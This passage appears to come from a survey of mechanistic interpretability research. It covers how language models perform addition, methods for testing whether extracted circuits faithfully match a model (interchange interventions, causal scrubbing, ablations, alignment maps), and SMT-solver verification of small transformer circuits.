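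When GPT-J gets a sum wrong, its answer is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%, so the last digit is usually right. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that the model was failing to carry, but sums that require carrying were no more common among the answers that were 10 too low. They found that the final logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so answers 10 away from the correct one also get high logits.

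The remaining conflict is over how the model gets from *a* and *b* to a + b. A clock would do this the same way for every pair, while a bag of heuristics would cover the pairs with many overlapping rules. Nanda and colleagues saw the products of sines and cosines in the combined output of the small modular network's neurons, but none of these studies has isolated the corresponding step in a language model. The evidence so far supports the view that some models store numbers as a helix, but it doesn't establish that they add by one uniform rule. In Llama, the evidence leans towards heuristics.

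*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) adds reasons for caution about both accounts. It examines Llama 3.2 1B after fine-tuning on arithmetic. The last digit of each input could be read from the model's activations, but the last digit of the sum was almost absent. Improving this representation did not help with longer numbers, and accuracy on them still collapsed. A model can thus represent numbers in an orderly way without having a general procedure for adding them.

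*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic as a cue that predicts the model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule. For example, when asked whether 3 km is longer than 500 m, a model might weigh the larger number (500) against the larger unit (km). The paper acknowledges that such an account doesn't uniquely identify the model's mechanism. This is also true of addition, where several sets of rules could fit the same neurons.

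The results also cover a narrow domain. GPT-J and the Llama models read a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma 2 9B reads each digit separately, so it needs extra steps to combine them. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that the attention circuit that moves numbers in direct arithmetic isn't enough for word problems or code.

### What a short summary leaves out

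If a model adds with a bag of heuristics, the heuristics can be written out, but the description is long. For Llama 3 8B, it would need 3,200 entries per operation, each stating when a neuron responds and which answers it supports. A readable rule such as "the result is between 150 and 180" makes an entry shorter but less accurate, because the neuron may miss some results in that range and respond to some outside it. An exact entry would have to include the neuron's response to every pair of numbers.

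The shortest summary is "return a + b". It agrees with Llama 3.1 8B on 98% of the 10,000 sums, so it would easily pass the 90% match that Huang and colleagues required of their extracted programs. But it is just the task's specification, and it mispredicts the model's answer on all of the roughly 200 sums the model gets wrong, which are the cases that matter to anyone who wants to know when it will fail.

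A summary can also miss a failure because the test inputs are too uniform. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that solve arithmetic problems without writing out the steps. The models often treat operations as if their order didn't matter. This works on examples that follow a fixed template, so "the model carries out the steps in order" would look like a good summary there. But accuracy collapses when the premises are shuffled.

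A better compromise for GPT-J would be a program that works out the sum's last digit and approximate size separately, and sometimes misses by ten. It would predict the most common kind of wrong number, but not which sums produce it. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the cause of such failures in Llama 3 8B by comparing 50 prompts the model answered correctly with 50 it answered incorrectly. The latter had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. To predict the errors, a program would have to keep the strength of each neuron's contribution, but simplifying the neurons into named rules discards it.

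## Testing whether the extracted algorithm is the one the model uses

Two algorithms can agree on every tested input and differ on others, as the two programs for closing a quotation do. Suppose a model has to continue *when Leo was at the store, Mia urged* with "him" or "her", whichever matches the first name. If every test prompt pairs a man with a woman, a program that looks up the first name gives the same answers as one that looks up the second name and returns the opposite pronoun. The two programs give different answers for *when Leo was at the store, Peter urged*: looking up the first name gives "him", while reversing the second gives "her".

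More varied prompts would separate these two programs, but some pairs of programs give the same output on every possible input. To add x, y and z, one program might compute x + y first and another y + z first, and testing outputs can't show which order a model uses. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore distinguishes "behavioural faithfulness", which covers only outputs, from "explanatory faithfulness", which also covers the intermediate steps. Testing those steps means intervening inside the model.

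### Swapping one value

Most such tests rest on the theory of causal abstraction, which treats both the program and the network as systems of variables that an experimenter can set. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if each program variable corresponds to a part of the network, and setting the variable affects the program's output in the same way that setting that part affects the network's output.

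The usual experiment is an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base *b* and a source *s*. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records the value at some location L. They then run it on the base, overwrite L with the recorded value, and let the computation finish. If L holds the program variable *v*, making the same swap in the program P should give the same output as in the model M:

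M(b; L ← L(s)) = P(b; v ← v(s))

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which this holds. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory, uses IIA to measure how closely a program approximates a network.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the network computes x + y, stores the sum at L, and then adds z. With (2, 3, 4) as the base input and (7, 1, 5) as the source input, the normal outputs are 9 and 13.

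| Hypothesis about L | Taken from the source | Kept from the base | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| L holds x + y | 7 + 1 = 8 | z = 4 | 12 |
| L holds y + z | 1 + 5 = 6 | x = 2 | 8 |

The network outputs 12, which refutes the second hypothesis. But some pairs of inputs can't distinguish the two hypotheses. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, both predict 12, because x and z change by the same amount. If the numbers are drawn at random from 1 to 10, this happens in 6.7% of pairs, so the wrong hypothesis would have an IIA of 6.7% rather than zero.

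*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares hypotheses like these on a small GPT-2 trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The hypotheses for each layer are that the numbers are still separate, that one of the three possible pairs has been summed, or that all three have been summed. Such a comparison can only rank the hypotheses someone thought of, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong ones may miss the structure that is there.

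A variable is rarely stored in its own set of neurons, so researchers usually make the swap in different coordinates. They apply a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, to the hidden vector, swap some of the new coordinates, and then apply φ⁻¹. Distributed alignment search learns φ by gradient descent, usually restricting it to rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that takes two pairs of objects and must classify whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Earlier work did not find this algorithm in sets of neurons, but did find it after rotating the coordinates of a layer.

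### Resampling everything the hypothesis calls irrelevant

An interchange intervention leaves the rest of the network running on the base input, so parts of the network outside the hypothesis may still contribute to the result. Causal scrubbing removes that contribution. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats a hypothesis as a claim about which activations one can replace with values from other inputs without affecting the behaviour. The method then makes those replacements and checks whether the behaviour persists.

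Suppose the hypothesis for the adding network is that L holds x + y, another location K holds z, and nothing else matters. For the input (2, 3, 4), the test can replace the value at L with its value on any input where x + y = 5, such as (1, 4, 9), and the value at K with its value on any input where z = 4, such as (8, 6, 4). It replaces all other values with ones from unrelated inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 9.

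Under the wrong hypothesis that L holds y + z and K holds x, L's value can come from (9, 1, 6), where y + z is still 7, and K's from (2, 8, 1), where x is still 2. But L actually holds x + y, which is 9 + 1 = 10, and K holds z, which is 1, so the network outputs 11 instead of 9.

Redwood Research used the method to refine accounts of how a small language model performs induction and how another model recognises balanced parentheses. The test is demanding because a hypothesis that is right about the main mechanism but omits a minor one will lose some performance. Researchers therefore tend to report the percentage of the model's loss that a hypothesis recovers, instead of a pass or fail.

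### Sufficiency, necessity and completeness

A circuit is sufficient if it still performs the task when everything else is ablated. It is necessary if ablating it makes the rest of the model fail. It is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, including parts that take over when others are damaged. To test completeness, researchers can ablate the same components in the circuit and the full model and check whether both respond the same way.

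Backup components can make any one of these tests misleading. For example, a model might have a component U that finds the right name, a component A that copies it to the output, and a component B that copies it only when A is missing, much like the backup name movers in GPT-2.

| Proposed circuit | Works alone | Model fails without it | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No |
| U and A | Yes | Yes | No |
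| U and B | Yes | Yes | No |
| U, A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ablating A switches on B, so if we tested only for necessity, we would rule out A, although A does the copying in every normal run. If we tested only for sufficiency, we would accept a circuit of U and B, which works once A is ablated. That circuit also passes the necessity test, because the model can't work without U. Deleting B shows that the circuit is wrong, because the circuit then fails while the full model still copies using A.

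The whole model would count as a complete circuit, so a circuit should also be minimal, with no superfluous parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* introduces statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, is localised and is minimal, and applies them to six published circuits. For two of them, removing 20% of the edges hardly changed how well the circuit approximated the model.

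### A replication of the weight-sparse circuits

Gao and colleagues describe the connections in their quotation-mark circuit as sufficient and necessary. A later replication tested whether circuits found by their pruning method match the intact model. It used weight-sparse models trained on simple stories. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" after a name, "him" or "her" in prompts like the one about Leo and Mia, and a question mark or a full stop.

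The main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits. But when the researcher compared the pruned circuits with the models they came from, several things were wrong:

- Pruning could find a circuit for a nonsense task. About 30 nodes were enough to produce "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10.
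- In one pronoun circuit, an attention head that focuses on the name in the intact model attended equally to every token. It still worked because pruning had kept only value channels that respond strongly to names.
- Some nodes changed their role. One distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the intact model.
- Circuits often generalised differently from the model. The researcher pruned one model 100 times using only prompts that paired a man with a woman, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when both people were of the same sex, as one would expect if they reversed the second name's pronoun. The intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those prompts.

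Layer normalisation may be partly responsible. Pruning shrinks the final residual-stream vector, and the normalisation then scales up what is left, so a few weak contributions can determine the answer. Freezing the scaling at its original values made the circuits much larger. They also generalised better in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one.

These failures don't necessarily apply to the circuits Gao and colleagues published. The replication replaced the activations of removed nodes with zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used average activations. The researcher conceded that averages might have been more faithful, and said the results are evidence against the pruning method, not against weight-sparse training.

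In the discussion that followed, a developer of parameter decomposition reported similar problems caused by deletions that cancel each other out. The suggested remedy, which parameter decomposition already uses, is to delete random or adversarially chosen subsets of the supposedly irrelevant parts. An adversary should have to choose one set of deletions for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual inputs.

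The researcher had also cited earlier work that used masks to extract working circuits from vision networks with random weights. Another commenter replied that a long enough search through random parts will always find something useful, and that this doesn't make working parts meaningless. That is fair, but if a search also succeeds on random weights, finding a circuit doesn't by itself show that the intact model uses it.

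### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation may score perfectly on these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

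One study found 85 circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, which are ways to label its neurons as logic gates so that every step agrees with the activations. When the researchers started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to map them onto the network with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm. In further networks trained on single logic gates, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training on several gates at once reduced the number but didn't eliminate the ambiguity.

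The totals overstate how much the explanations disagree, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. The more serious finding is that two different algorithms both had perfect IIA. Choosing the sparsest explanation did not resolve the disagreement in their experiments. The experiments used toy networks on toy tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models might behave differently, but they think anyone who believes this should show why.

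According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement between a program and a network under all corresponding interventions does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable. Several equally good explanations may be acceptable if the goal is only to predict or steer the network, but knowing what happens when part of the network changes also requires the correct location of each variable.

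### When the alignment map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result about alignment maps. If φ can be any reversible function, then any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it, under these conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
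- Different inputs always give different hidden vectors, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden vector that produces it.
- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from actual inputs. If every input has its own hidden vector, φ can in effect work as a lookup table that gives the value of any variable in the algorithm for each input. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can return a vector that makes the network produce whatever output the algorithm requires. This can happen even if the network does not contain the algorithm, because the map φ does.

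In experiments, the problem also appeared in networks that couldn't do the task. On indirect object identification, a nonlinear map reached 100% IIA on Pythia language models with random weights. Linear maps did nearly as well only on trained models. The nonlinear maps failed when the training and test prompts used different names, which suggests they had partly memorised the names.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable if there is independent evidence that the model stores the variable linearly. Geiger and colleagues note that, as of 2025, nobody had found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such variables. But searches that assume linearity would be unlikely to find variables stored nonlinearly.

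Linear maps can also produce false positives. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show how a map can join a direction that merely distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output. Suppose *g* is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, while *n* is negative for a singular verb and positive for a plural one. A linear map could use the coordinates g and n − 3g. Swapping the first while holding the second fixed changes *n* too:

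n_new = n_base + 3(g_source − g_base)

When the base is masculine and singular (g = −1, n = −1) and the source is feminine, the swap raises *n* to 5 and the verb becomes plural. This makes gender appear to control verb number, although the model never uses gender that way. The 2026 paper produced this effect in Pythia 1B with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

The same kind of map also seemed to find a variable in Llama 3.1 8B that records whether the last digits of a sum produce a carry. Swapping the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps worked well. But the direction that detected the carry was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer, and the map could also link the carry to changes in the answer other than 10. Removing the two-dimensional space that contained both directions lowered accuracy only from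 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need that space for addition, although other components may have compensated.

Testing on new inputs is a better safeguard than only restricting the maps. Geiger and colleagues argue that an algorithm is a useful explanation if it predicts what the model will do in unfamiliar cases. For example, if a model has a general method for checking whether a price lies between two others, the same internal variable should work for prices in Canadian dollars and in Turkish lira. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict behaviour on such variants. They are inclined to accept even a contrived map for a single, precisely defined behaviour, because it still lets an experimenter control the network, but that standard is too weak for anyone who wants to know when the model will fail.

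Axiomatic validation instead sets conditions in advance. For example, each program step must match its part of the network both in isolation and after all the preceding steps. This catches explanations that get the right output through wrong intermediate values. It doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, since the hundreds of interpretations per XOR circuit had already passed a step-by-step consistency check.

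### Tests to demand before accepting an extraction

1. Results on inputs that played no part in finding the circuit or fitting the map, including unfamiliar names, numbers or wording.
2. At least one rival algorithm, tested on inputs or swaps where the two predict different outputs.
3. Ablations of the circuit and of everything outside it, followed by matching deletions in the circuit and the full model to look for backups.
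4. Resampling of the parts the hypothesis calls irrelevant, in random or adversarial combinations, with a clear account of where the replacement values came from.
5. A comparison of attention patterns and activations in the extracted circuit with those in the intact model.
6. The same search on a model with random weights and on a nonsense task. If it succeeds there too, a high score on the real task means little.
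7. For any learned alignment map, the class of maps allowed and the effect of ablating the subspace it found.
8. Repeated searches from different random starts, with a report of every distinct circuit or algorithm that passed.

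## Checking a circuit against its specification with a solver

Interventions test a circuit on inputs that an experimenter picked. An SMT solver can sometimes settle the matter for the whole domain. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", and such a solver takes a logical and arithmetical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. To check a circuit, a researcher writes its operations and weights as a formula, adds the specification, and asks the solver for a violation:

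is there an x in the domain with C(x) ≠ S(x)?

If no such x exists, the circuit meets its specification on the whole domain. If one exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample. The solver can also run out of time or return "unknown", which leaves open whether the circuit meets its specification.

In a made-up circuit for closing quotations, a is 1 if a double quotation is open and 0 otherwise, and b is the same for single quotations. The circuit picks the double mark when max(2a − b, 0) − 0.5 is positive. If exactly one quotation is open, the value is 1.5 for a double one and −0.5 for a single one, so the solver finds no violation. Adding prompts with a single quotation inside a double one, where the single mark has to come first, introduces the case a = b = 1. The value is then 0.5, so the circuit wrongly picks the double mark, and the solver returns this case.

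### Why transformers are hard to encode

Solvers cope well with addition, multiplication by constants, comparisons and splits into cases. The "max" in the example is a split into two cases. Several parts of a standard transformer don't reduce to these operations:

- Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Nobody knows a general procedure for deciding formulas that contain exponentials.
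- Layer normalisation divides by a square root that depends on the input.
- GELU, the nonlinear function in GPT-2's MLPs, is a smooth curve with no straight pieces.
- An attention score multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the prompt. The resulting weight then multiplies a value that also depends on it. To the solver, these are products of unknowns.

Somani replaces some of these parts before training. LeakyReLU takes the place of GELU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, so it has two straight pieces. Sparsemax takes the place of softmax. It subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

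weight_i = max(score_i − τ, 0), with τ chosen so that the weights sum to 1

For scores of 1, 0.6 and −1, sparsemax has a threshold of 0.3 and gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, while softmax would give about 0.55, 0.37 and 0.07. Sparsemax needs only case splits, but the products of unknowns remain. Solvers can handle such products in principle, but the work grows so fast that they cannot check an ordinary attention head in a model the size of GPT-2.

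### Four properties to prove

Somani's framework, posted in May 2026 and revised in July, defines four properties of a circuit C on a domain D. As in the quotation task, C(x) is the candidate token that the circuit ranks highest on prompt x, and P(x) is the reference program's answer.

| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | For all x in D: C(x) = P(x) |
| Edge necessity | For every edge e of C, there is an x in D with C(x) ≠ C₋ₑ(x) |
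| Invariance | For all x and x′ in D with R(x, x′): C(x) = C(x′) |
| Robustness | For all x in D, and all η whose entries lie between −ε and ε: G(r(x) + η) = G(r(x)) |

C₋ₑ is the circuit with edge e's contribution set to zero. R(x, x′) holds when two prompts differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the words inside the quotation. r(x) is the circuit's final residual-stream vector, and G maps that vector to a token. For edge necessity, the solver searches for one prompt per edge on which deleting the edge changes the answer. For every other property, it searches for a violation.

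The four properties overlap. If the circuit agrees with the program everywhere, and the program's answer depends only on the opening mark, changing the other words can't affect the circuit's answer. Invariance is more useful when there is no full specification, because one can require that irrelevant changes have no effect without specifying the right answer.

The first trial used a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. Somani trained it on closing quotations and closing brackets until it made no mistakes, then extracted a circuit with three edges for quotations and one with six for brackets. Each task had 128 possible inputs, and the solver proved all four properties for both circuits. Somani treats the equivalence proof mainly as a check on the encoding because there are so few inputs.

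### How far the final vector can move

Without a final normalisation step, the largest safe change to the final vector has an exact formula. Suppose the circuit prefers token a to token b, and u(a) and u(b) are their vectors from the logit formula. The radius is

ρ(x) = (logit(a) − logit(b)) / Σ_i |u_i(a) − u_i(b)|

Suppose the margin in the numerator is 0.6 and the sum in the denominator is 40. If no entry of the final vector changes by more than ε, the margin can shrink by at most 40ε, so the choice is safe as long as ε is below 0.6/40 = 0.015. Changing every entry by 0.014 in the worst direction reduces the margin by 0.56, to 0.04. Changing every entry by 0.016 in the worst direction reduces it by 0.64, which flips the answer.

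This guarantee covers small errors at the last step of the computation, such as rounding, but not changes from rewording the prompt, which can move the final vector much further and in a particular direction.

Normalisation hinders such proofs even in a form designed for solvers. Somani's replacement for layer normalisation, called Signed L1 BandNorm, centres the vector and then brings the total size of its positive entries and the total size of its negative entries within set limits. This needs only case splits, but the verifier must then prove that a disturbance can't move the vector from one case to another. In one retrained small model, half the inputs of each task were too close to a boundary between cases, so the verifier returned "unknown" for them, although a search found no disturbance that changed an answer.

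Removing normalisation worked better than training with BandNorm. Somani started from a model the size of GPT-2 that already used sparsemax and LeakyReLU, replaced all 25 layer normalisations with fixed scalings during 5,000 steps of further training, and merged the scalings into the neighbouring weights. The loss rose by only 0.0087, to 3.2056, which was 0.1124 lower than that of the best model trained with BandNorm. This extends Baroni and colleagues' earlier result to sparsemax attention.

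### Looking for an exact circuit in GPT-2

At this size a solver still couldn't handle the attention heads, so Somani first looked for small circuits that were at least right on every prompt tried. The pilot dataset was defective because its 128 prompts were 16 templates repeated eight times. In each of three stricter rounds that followed, Somani chose the circuits on one set of prompts, tested them once on a fresh set, and then added that set to the material for the next round.

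| Prompts used for selection | Fresh prompts | Quotation circuit | Bracket circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 right | 247 right |
| 512 | 256 | 256 right | 255 right |
| 768 | 512 | 511 right, 17 edges | 512 right, 340 edges |

The bracket circuit eventually got everything right, but it kept all 144 attention heads, so it was hardly a circuit. The quotation circuit made no errors on two rounds of new prompts, but then got a later prompt wrong.

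The contrast between the tasks is odd, because both call for finding the opening symbol and copying its type. Somani concludes that the difference comes from how this particular model spreads the two behaviours over its parts. An algorithm's simplicity is therefore a poor guide to the size of an exact circuit for it.

### Installing a program in the model

Somani then changed the model until the solver could prove something about it. The domain became all 1,280 prompts from the last round, with none held back for testing. The quotation circuit contained two attention heads, 7.11 (head 11 in layer 7) and 9.0. For each head, a search through simple rules about token identities and positions found a program that could determine which tokens the head attends to. These programs replaced the heads' queries and keys, which removed the products that the solver had been unable to handle. Somani kept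 the matrices that determine what each head copies.

The altered model made some mistakes, and two retraining runs of 10,000 steps failed to restore exact answers. Retraining succeeded after a bug fix and a change to the training signal, but deleting both program heads then changed none of the model's choices. Its correct answers therefore didn't depend on the readable program inside it. Training penalties meant to make the model depend on the program narrowed its margins but changed no answers.

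To find out whether retraining had created this bypass, Somani tested the model from before the programs were inserted. With both heads deleted, it still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. The bypass already existed, much like the backup name movers in GPT-2, and retraining had only extended it to the remaining 24 prompts. With the whole selected circuit deleted, the model was right on only 710 prompts, little better than guessing between two marks.

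Freezing every parameter outside the two program heads worked, a method Somani calls constrained calibration. Training can then change only those heads, so deleting them afterward gives exactly the same model as deleting them before training. It follows logically, without a test, that training can't build a new bypass. Adjusting two numbers, one output strength for each head, was enough to get all 1,280 prompts right. The final version also adjusted what the heads copy. This slightly improved the model's predictions on ordinary text, though its perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) was 25.57, still above the 24.67 measured before the programs went in.

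A last extraction dropped head 9.0 and left a chain of three edges:

embedding → MLP 0 → program head 7.11 → the two logits

In outline, it matches Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit.

The verifier proved all four properties for this circuit in 66.61 seconds. It first computed the fixed part of the circuit in exact fractions, which took 16 seconds, and then checked the 1,280 prompts in 51 seconds. For a given prompt, the program determines where the head attends, and exact arithmetic determines which piece of each LeakyReLU applies, so no unknowns remain for the solver to search over. The older encoding, which kept every intermediate value as a variable, took about 494 seconds to build for a single prompt. At that rate, the whole list would take roughly a week.

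Robustness held at the chosen ε of 0.01, since the smallest certified radius was 0.0151 and the median was 0.0226. In the edge necessity check, deleting any one of the three edges changed the answer on 640 prompts, exactly half. This is expected of a chain, because cutting any link stops information about the prompt from reaching the logits, so the circuit gives the same answer to every prompt. The equivalence and robustness results are therefore more informative.

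### What the proof applies to

Somani limits the claim to a modified model, a declared list of prompts, and a choice between two tokens. The proof doesn't establish that the original model's attention follows the program, or that the original contains a circuit with three edges. Somani writes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". The circuit fails on a short synthetic prompt outside the list, which Somani publishes as a boundary of the claim. The second route, though frozen and measured, is also still active in the finished model.

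The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and some of its findings rest on one training run. The code and a record for each prompt are public, so others can check the proof fairly easily. It is less clear whether the method works for other behaviours. Somani planned to apply it to brackets as well but leaves that out of the paper. The search also covers only simple rules about tokens and positions, which would not describe most of what attention heads do.

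The result is still useful for engineering, because a developer who needs one narrow behaviour to be dependable could install a program for it and prove that later calibration hasn't disturbed anything else. Someone who wants to know what an existing model is doing learns more from the failures, especially the program that was present in a correct model but didn't affect its choices.

### Addition circuits reused in a larger model

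An earlier project also moved a well-understood part into a bigger network, but its result about freezing was the opposite. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained transformers with two or three layers to add and subtract numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Of the 46 models in the paper's current version, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions.

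Addition is hard for the model when a carry runs through several digits, because the model writes the leftmost digit of the answer first. An earlier one-layer model answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. The algorithm that Quirke and colleagues found in the accurate models gives each pair of digits one of three labels. A sum of 10 or more gets 1 (a carry), a sum of 8 or less gets 0 (no carry), and a sum of 9 gets U (uncertain), because whether it carries depends on the digits to its right. To combine two neighbouring labels, the model keeps the left one unless it is U, in which case it takes the right one. In 555 + 448, the labels from left to right are U, U and 1. They combine to 1, so the answer, 1003, starts with 1.

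The algorithm is provably correct for numbers of any length, but the evidence that the networks use it comes from experiments with ablations and swapped activations. "Verified" is therefore a weaker claim here than it is for Somani's circuit.

To reuse the addition circuit, the team copied an accurate addition model's weights into the first two layers of a larger model and trained that model on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. Most models trained this way soon did both accurately. In one of them, 48 of the 96 units in use (attention heads or MLPs at particular token positions) came from the addition model. The larger model still used 42 of those 48 for addition, and it used 40 for subtraction with a positive answer and 29 for subtraction with a negative answer, with many used for all three.

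When the team instead restored the copied weights every 100 steps to preserve the circuit, accuracy fell. Reusing the circuit therefore saved training time, but no guarantee transferred to the final model, because its circuit was no longer the one they had examined. Somani could keep a guarantee by freezing the host model and training only the inserted part. But that host already did the task almost perfectly, while the larger arithmetic model still had to learn subtraction.

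Later work on these models strengthened the evidence but also exposed gaps in it. An automated search found the same basic circuit in all 27 accurate models that could add. A five-digit addition model kept 94% of its accuracy when all but its mapped units were fixed at their averages. Keeping a random set of the same size instead preserved none. In a six-digit model trained on addition and subtraction, the map preserved only about half of the accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer and 37% on those with a negative one. The search had missed about ten units that back one another up, because deleting any one of them had little effect. With these restored, accuracy on subtraction rose to at least 94%. The team does not claim that large language models add this way, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's two parallel paths suggest that it does not.

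### Checking a stand-in for the circuit

Somani offers a weaker method that doesn't require altering the model. A small piecewise-linear network, the surrogate, is trained to reproduce the circuit's outputs on a bounded set of abstract inputs. A search then proposes a program built from counters, toggles and simple conditions, and the solver looks for an input on which the program and the surrogate disagree. A conclusion about the original model requires the circuit to agree with the model, the surrogate with the circuit, and the program with the surrogate, but the solver proves only the last of these agreements.

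Somani tried this on two tasks based on Gao and colleagues' sparse circuits. For brackets, the solver proved that the program and the surrogate always agree. For quotations, the program had matched every example used to select it, but the solver found a three-token input on which it and the surrogate disagree: an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The circuit and the surrogate both output a single quotation mark, while the program output a double one. The program's answer is correct under the ordinary rule for closing quotations, but the circuit makes a mistake on this input, so the program describes it incorrectly. Comparing the program only with the specification would have missed this.

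The surrogate could match the circuit so closely because there were few enough inputs to check them all. A continuous region would require a proven bound on the gap between the two, like the one Ladner and Althoff computed for sparse autoencoders.

### Finding circuits that come with a guarantee

In all of these cases the proof comes after the search for a circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, from February 2026, puts the verifier inside the search. The algorithm goes through the components one at a time, as ACDC does with edges, but removes a component only if a verifier can prove that the smaller circuit still agrees with the model. Agreement has to hold over a continuous region around each example:

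|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of the example

Here f_G and f_C are the outputs of the full network and the circuit, usually the logit of the correct class. Verifiers normally accept one network at a time, so the team joins the model and a copy of the circuit into a single network that feeds the same input to both. The verifier then checks whether their outputs can ever differ by more than δ.

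A second guarantee covers the values that replace the parts of the model left out of the circuit. The verifier checks that the circuit stays within δ of the model for all values those parts could take when the model runs on some input in a region, instead of fixing them at zero or an average.

The experiments used four small vision networks. The times below are averages for finding one circuit.

| Task | Units to choose from | Time with samples | Time with proofs | Circuit size, samples and proofs | Sampled circuits that hold over the region |
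|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Neurons in layers of 13, 11 and 10 | 0.3 s | 612 s | 12.6 and 15.8 | 19% |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.1 s | 991 s | 28.9 and 29.6 | 28% |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 0.2 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 and 19.2 | 46.5% |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 and 6.8 | 9.5% |

A filter is a unit that detects the same pattern anywhere in an image. Circuits found from samples were slightly smaller than the proven circuits, but most of them failed somewhere in the region, even though no pixel changed by more than 0.015. The proven circuits held throughout the region by construction.

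Each circuit covered only three images of one class and their surroundings, far less than a whole behaviour. For the digits, δ was 2, so the circuit's logit for the right digit could be off by up to 2, and the circuit might still choose another digit. When the team instead required the right digit to stay ahead of the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits passed. Guarantees over larger regions also allow less pruning. With changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, the average digit circuit grew to about 29 of 34 neurons. In the photograph network, guarding against all replacement values took about 90 minutes per circuit and kept 66 of the 72 filters.

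The paper also distinguishes four meanings of "minimal", using a toy network that combines six parts by XOR, written ⊕. The parts are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v₆ = 0. Equal parts cancel in pairs, so the network computes x₂.

| Kind of minimal circuit | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is indispensable | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
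| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

If equivalence holds, Somani's edge necessity amounts to local minimality. The set v₁, v₂, v₃ would meet this condition, even though v₂ and v₃ only cancel each other.

Stronger kinds of minimality require more proofs. In a network with n components, the number of proofs grows with log n for a quasi-minimal circuit, but can be on the order of n² for a locally minimal one. One pass through the components is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. The toy network doesn't meet this condition, because v₁ works alone but stops working when v₂ is added. The team proves that the condition holds if the circuit meets both guarantees together, the region of replacement values is at least as large as the region of inputs,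 and any mixture of reachable activations is also reachable. The last requirement is strong for a real network, because its activations depend on one another.

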